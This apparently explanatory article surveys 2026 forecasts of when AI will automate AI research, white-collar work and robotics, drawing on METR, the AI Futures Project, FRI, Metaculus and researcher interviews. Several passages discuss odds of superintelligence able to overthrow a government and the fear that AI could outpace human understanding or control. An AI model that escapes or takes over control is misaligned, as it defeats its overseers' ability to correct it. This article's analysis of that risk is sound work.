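Everything depends on how quickly the pace itself is rising. Suppose it starts at twice the old one:

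- If it stays there, the next year brings two years' worth of progress.
- If it doubles every six months, the year brings about 4.3 years' worth.
- If it doubles every three months, the year brings nearly 11.

METR's published figure is an average over about a year, so it can't show which of these is happening. Cotra's extrapolation is best taken as a warning about what compounding would lead to.

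Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, reached a similar view in three lectures in November, speaking for himself. He expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of the odds as a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. In 2018 Christiano had also put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, but gave no deadline.

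AI researchers in general do not share these views, and neither do most people who worry about AI taking over. Mother Jones reports a consensus in the latter community that such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. The magazine also describes the community as small and closely connected. Cotra and Christiano, for example, are married, so their forecasts are probably not independent.

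### When AI could take over the research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI research accelerates sharply during 2027. In the scenario, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but its members' median dates were somewhat later.

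In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* gave 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

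*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that by August, Kokotajlo's median forecast was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance of a date by June 2027 and a 10% chance of one after October 2070.

One of their simpler methods shows how sensitive such dates are to the starting estimate. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. The same formula would give February 2027 if it started from the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October. But the 12-fold figure covers the staff's work in general, and METR considered it very weak evidence.

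After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

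They reached these dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations of recent progress, of Anthropic's automation figures and of reported uplift gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. In the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on the same two sources, METR's report and Anthropic's own figures. The group published in a hurry and warned of possible errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

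In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that the group now infers from METR's report. The model may have been wrong, but its low probability is also a reason to suspect that METR's central estimate is too high. If Anthropic's pace were 1.3 times the old one, which METR would not find surprising, AI would account for only about a 1.2-fold speed-up.

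thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

In forecasts made before METR's report, broader groups gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, its June 2026 report, gives median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. On 26 July, the medians on Metaculus, a site where users forecast events, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave 2034 as his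 median for AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs in *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June.

| Forecaster | Asked or published in 2026 | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's experts | April–May | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Alexander | June | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
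| Metaculus | July | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | August | AI replaces a company's software engineers | November 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI replaces the best AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | November | Superintelligence that could overthrow a government | One in three within a year |

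### How definitions widen the gap

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions. An AI could replace every AI researcher and still be worse than a good lawyer or psychotherapist. Under FRI's definition, a single difficult profession could delay the date by years. FRI's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median respondent thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

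The AI Futures Project assumes in its dates that companies go as fast as they technically can. A forecaster who expects pauses or regulation would give a later date for the same technology.

Some people use "transformative AI" to mean AI that is widely used as well as capable. Alexander separates the date when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from the date when it does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. A long gap elsewhere in the economy wouldn't prevent a fast takeoff, because a company can use a new model for its own research almost at once.

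Different definitions don't fully explain the differences between these dates, however. Alexander's milestone of 90% of knowledge work is, if anything, easier to reach than all white-collar work, yet his median is years later than the AI Futures Project's new forecasts. He wrote before METR's report, and he called recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blanks in his model. The largest substantive disagreement behind the dates is probably over whether AI will speed up its own development.

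### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 also expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints, and one expected change to be gradual and observable. The fear that AI would develop faster than humans could understand or control it came up in 17 interviews.

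These numbers can't be generalized to the whole profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. They found seven participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. People who write about intelligence explosions, or whose colleagues recommend them for having thought deeply about the subject, probably take the idea more seriously than most. However, the interviewers deliberately included critics.

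The seven current employees of frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. The nine academics were more divided. Several saw major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

Participants explained the difference partly by experience. Laboratory staff said they had seen earlier objections to AI progress proved wrong. Academics described a culture shaped by decades of broken promises about AI, in which anyone who talked about an intelligence explosion risked looking like a crackpot. The difference also arises because people who already believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, and the companies have investors to impress. METR later found no bottleneck likely to stop progress at Anthropic within a year, which fits the laboratory staff's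 view better but doesn't show that an explosion will follow.

"Automation" also means different things in these sources. Davidson and Houlden assume AI that can do all AI research, while the interviewers asked about AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, which today's systems arguably already do.

### Dates for robots

Most of these forecasts exclude robots by definition. An automated AI researcher works entirely on computers, white-collar work involves little physical labor, and FRI's definition covers only mainly non-physical jobs. Metaculus' question about the first general AI system is an exception, because one of its conditions requires the system to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. That condition may explain some of the four years between the site's two dates. However, a robot that meets it might still be unable to do useful work in a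 setting it hasn't seen before, such as an unfamiliar kitchen.

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson estimated that home robots would take 15 years, which means they would arrive in about 2040. That is 13 years after the AI Futures Project's date for automated AI research. Home robots could arrive sooner if AI took over robotics research.

The most aggressive forecasts allow for AI that can do all white-collar work by the end of 2027. If better software then took one to two years to make existing robots reliable, they would be ready by the end of 2028 or 2029. In Binder's model of the transition, reaching 20 million robots would take about four more years, with factories running day and night. Even on this very early schedule, robots would become common around 2032 or 2033, about five years after AI could do all white-collar work. Starting from Alexander's median of 2034 would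 put the same stage at around 2040.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI much more often than they have overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. He published it in October, before METR's report.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
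|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

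Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most other forecasters' but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet fully validated the proof.

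This record is a good reason to distrust the latest dates, and FRI thinks its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But most of the misses concern tests whose answers are easy to check, where AI improves fastest. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters who underestimated progress on mathematics scores may not be equally wrong about how quickly AI will learn to choose good research projects.

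The AI Futures Project's record is mixed in the same way. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. A writer on the blog Second Thoughts had objected that an earlier overall figure of 65% mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data-centre construction. The group estimated at the time that AI's help to researchers had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Three months after the August update, the group concluded from METR's report that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

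The optimists will soon face a harder test, because Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before METR's report, gave that about a 6% chance.
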